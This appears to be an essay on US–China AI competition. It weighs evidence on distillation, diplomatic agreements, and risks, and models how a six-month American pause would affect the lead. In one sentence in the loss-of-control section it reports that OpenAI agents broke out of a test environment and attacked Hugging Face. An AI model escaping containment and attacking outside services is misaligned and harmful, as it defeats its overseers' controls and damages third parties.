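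Anthropic's best evidence that Chinese developers depend on American models concerns MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected almost half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, evidently because it valued training on the newest model's outputs. Kimi K3's weakness at hacking also fits this explanation, if The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* is right that Anthropic's filters kept hacking examples out of Moonshot's data.

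Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is evidence on the other side. It came close to Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview at building cyberattacks, a skill Z.ai could hardly have copied from Anthropic's filtered public models. GLM-5.3 may have learned general programming from American models, but much of its hacking skill probably came from Z.ai's own training.

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Each side has an interest in its answer, because American officials want support for restrictions and Chinese developers want credit for their work. A fair test would be to train the same model with and without the outputs of American models, but nobody appears to have published one for a leading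 Chinese model.

A slowdown in American progress would eventually slow the followers too if they depend heavily on American models. If they depend on those models only a little, they could continue at nearly their present speed and take the lead.

The accusation that China copies American models complicates the argument that the United States cannot slow down. The House chairmen write that Beijing is "using stolen intelligence to close the gap". The more of China's progress this theft explains, the less likely China is to race ahead while American developers wait. The chairmen can reply that stolen answers remain useful for years and that a company can learn to make progress without copying. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, however, warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

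### Whether China would slow down too

The second step is a prediction, so the evidence comes mostly from what the two governments say. President Trump and President Xi met three times in 2026. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising".

At the September summit in Washington, the American and Chinese governments committed in writing to hold a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are nearly identical. The White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and said the next exchange would take place by November, while the Chinese government wrote "AI" and said "in November". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety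 channel* reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, but that analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they still agreed on "minimum guardrails".

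The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

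None of these agreements requires anyone to train models more slowly. A channel for incidents could help after an accident, and a rule about military decisions limits how armies use AI but doesn't limit how capable it becomes.

In public, Xi has sounded more willing than Trump to restrain AI. This is weak evidence against the second step, because a country that is behind gains if the country ahead slows down, even if it doesn't intend to slow down itself. Trump's position is also what one might expect from the country ahead. Actions would be better evidence than speeches. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, and China's Ministry of Commerce has proposed an approval system for exports of frontier models, but these measures concern release and don't show that a Chinese developer would delay training.

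Even an agreement to slow down would be hard to verify. Large data centers are difficult to hide, but an inspector would still have to determine whether one was training a new model or serving customers. Developers could also use distillation and better algorithms to improve their models with less computing power, so limiting it would not fully limit progress.

The second step also applies only to an unconditional slowdown. The United States could offer to slow down only as long as China verifiably did the same. If China refused, the United States would lose little and would have better evidence of Chinese intentions than the speeches have provided. A supporter of the argument can reply that China might accept and then cheat, which makes verification the main obstacle.

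### What a Chinese lead would change

The third step combines three dangers, and a slowdown would affect them differently.

| Danger | What it mainly depends on | Possible effect of an American slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| A government uses AI for repression or war | Which governments have capable AI, and how far ahead they are | Greater danger if China takes the lead |
| People lose control of an AI system | How carefully its developer works | Less danger if developers use the time for safety |
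| Criminals misuse published weights | What the best open-weight models can do | Less danger if Chinese developers depend on American models, otherwise little change |

The case for the third step is strongest on the first danger. Remler argues that AI lets the Chinese state watch 1.4 billion people on a scale no human bureaucracy could match, and that faster military decisions could matter in a conflict over Taiwan. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found Chinese military researchers using outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

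China does not need to lead in AI to use it for surveillance. Remler similarly argues that a Chinese system able to suppress dissent at scale is a threat even if an American one is better. An American lead may deter an attack or give the United States time to prepare defenses, but it does little for people already living under surveillance in China. American models can also contribute to that danger when Chinese institutions train their own models on the answers.

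Loss of control is a danger whichever country leads. Agents from OpenAI, an American company, broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. A supporter of the argument can still prefer an American lead because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored higher than any Chinese company in the Future of Life Institute's safety index. However, that advantage will last only if the companies keep up their precautions while competing. Cutting precautions to stay ahead would sacrifice some of the safety that the lead was supposed to protect.

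The danger from published weights depends on what developers publish rather than on who leads. Anthropic warns that models built through unauthorized distillation are unlikely to keep the original models' safeguards, and that the risk multiplies if their developers publish the weights. If Anthropic is right, each advance in a public American model can soon become an advance in a downloadable Chinese one. Faster American progress would then spread dangerous abilities faster, unless American companies could stop the copying.

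### The same argument from Beijing

A Chinese official could make the argument in reverse:

1. American developers are ahead and have far more computing power.
2. They would not slow down if Chinese developers did.
3. The United States would use a lasting lead to keep China weak and dependent.
4. So Chinese restraint would make China less safe.

Much of the evidence for this argument comes from American policy. Washington has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022 and announced further restrictions on November 16, 2026, three days before Trump met Xi. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over chips was still unresolved after the meeting. Trump's opposition to regulation supports the argument's second step.

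China has responded by trying to depend less on the United States. Jin and colleagues note that its five-year plans make technological self-reliance a national priority. They also find that after the 2022 restrictions, Chinese research shifted toward methods that save computing power, such as compressing models and running them on small devices. Asia Times describes a consensus among Chinese commentators that further American curbs will only push Chinese companies toward self-sufficiency.

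Defenders of the chip restrictions reply that the restrictions limit China's military and slow its developers. Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for them, because collecting and using millions of answers also takes advanced chips. But Reuters concludes that distillation could undercut the restrictions by letting Chinese developers draw on American work. Both are possible, since a developer can get more out of each chip and still need chips.

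The two arguments reinforce each other. When American officials say the United States will never slow down, they give Beijing a reason to believe that Chinese restraint would go unanswered, and Chinese officials can do the same to Washington. But if the United States really is ahead, it can make the first move more easily than China, because it can give up some of its lead without falling behind.

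### Whether the two countries want the same thing

Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, argues that the United States and China are racing toward different goals. In his account, American companies want the strongest model, while China wants the most widely used ones and therefore favors models that are cheap, open-weight and easy to export.

Osaji points to policies that lower the cost of computing. China's central government has taken more control over where data centers go, because local governments were building them without enough demand or electricity. It is also connecting data centers so that companies can use idle machines, and moving heavy computing work to western provinces, where energy is easier to obtain. In 2024 China announced a plan to share open-weight models, expertise and infrastructure with developing countries.

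The House chairmen see a similar strategy but judge it more harshly. They report that China's State Council wants an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They also quote researchers at a state academy who describe combining "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", meaning customers start with a cheap product and then find it hard to leave.

The evidence that China wants wide adoption is good, but it does not show that China has given up on building the strongest model. Osaji acknowledges that Beijing is still investing in innovation and wants to lead the world in AI. Remler notes that China's latest five-year plan lists AI first among frontier technologies, and that Xi calls technology "the main arena of international competition". Chinese companies may stress price and openness because they lack the chips to win on capability. In that case,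 their priorities could change once they caught up.

If Osaji is right, the argument against slowing down is weaker, because China would have less reason to spend scarce computing power on overtaking the United States if it paused. Faster American progress would also do little to win users. An Indonesian company that wants a cheap model to run on its own servers gains nothing from a more powerful closed model it cannot afford. The United States could compete for that customer by publishing good open-weight models, even while its developers paused work on the most powerful models.

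### A six-month pause

Suppose American developers stop improving their models for six months, and Chinese developers start six months behind. The Chinese developers would catch up by the end of the pause only if they could keep up their speed as they ran out of American work to copy.

A simple calculation shows how dependence could change the result. Let the normal American speed be 1, and measure the gap in months of normal American progress. The Chinese speed is then

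speed = r + (1 − r) × (gap / 6)

Here r is the speed Chinese developers could maintain with nothing left to copy. At the usual gap of six months, their speed in the formula is 1, which means they keep pace with American developers. As the gap shrinks, their speed falls toward r. The table compares low dependence on copying (r = 0.8) with high dependence (r = 0.2). Both values are illustrative because nobody has measured r.

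| American lead | Low dependence | High dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pause | 6 months | 6 months |
| After a six-month pause | 0.6 months | 1.9 months |
| One year after work resumes | 2.4 months | 5.2 months |
| After a 12-month pause instead | China leads by 4.2 months | About level |

The United States loses most of its lead during a six-month pause whether or not Chinese developers depend heavily on American models, but China does not clearly move ahead. Heavy dependence gives the lead only limited protection because Chinese developers can still copy American models released before the pause. Dependence matters more afterward, when the lead mostly returns within a year if dependence is heavy but stays small for much longer if it is not.

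The result also depends on the starting lag. With a lag of four months, which is closer to the estimates for hacking, China would finish the pause 1.2 months ahead under low dependence, while the United States would still lead by half a month under high dependence. A supporter of the argument could therefore accept a general pause of a few months but oppose one in work on cyber defense.

American companies could also protect the lead by preventing distillation during the pause. If they stopped all copying at once, the Chinese speed would fall to r, and the remaining lead would be 1.2 months under low dependence and 4.8 months under high dependence. They are unlikely to stop it completely, because Chinese developers have already stored many answers. Still, better security and a pause work well together. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios argued in April that distilled abilities might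 not last as detection improved, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

The calculation leaves out several things that could change the result. American companies have unreleased models, so their true lead may be larger than six months. China could increase its spending if it saw a chance to win, or it could join the pause. If Chinese developers took the lead and kept publishing their weights, American developers could download those models and learn from them.

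Losing part of a lead does not by itself make the world less safe, so the fourth step needs a comparison. A pause reduces the overall danger if

danger removed by the pause > added chance of a Chinese lead × added danger from such a lead

Suppose a pause raises the chance of a lasting Chinese lead by 10 percentage points, and such a lead would raise the chance of a catastrophe by 20 points. The pause then adds 2 points to the chance of a catastrophe, so it is worthwhile if it lowers that chance by more than 2 points in other ways. If the pause raised the chance of a Chinese lead by 50 points, the reduction would have to exceed 10 points. The size of the reduction would depend on how the developers used the time. Six months of work on security and alignment might justify a smaller American lead, but a pause in which they only saved up computing power for a larger training run would not.
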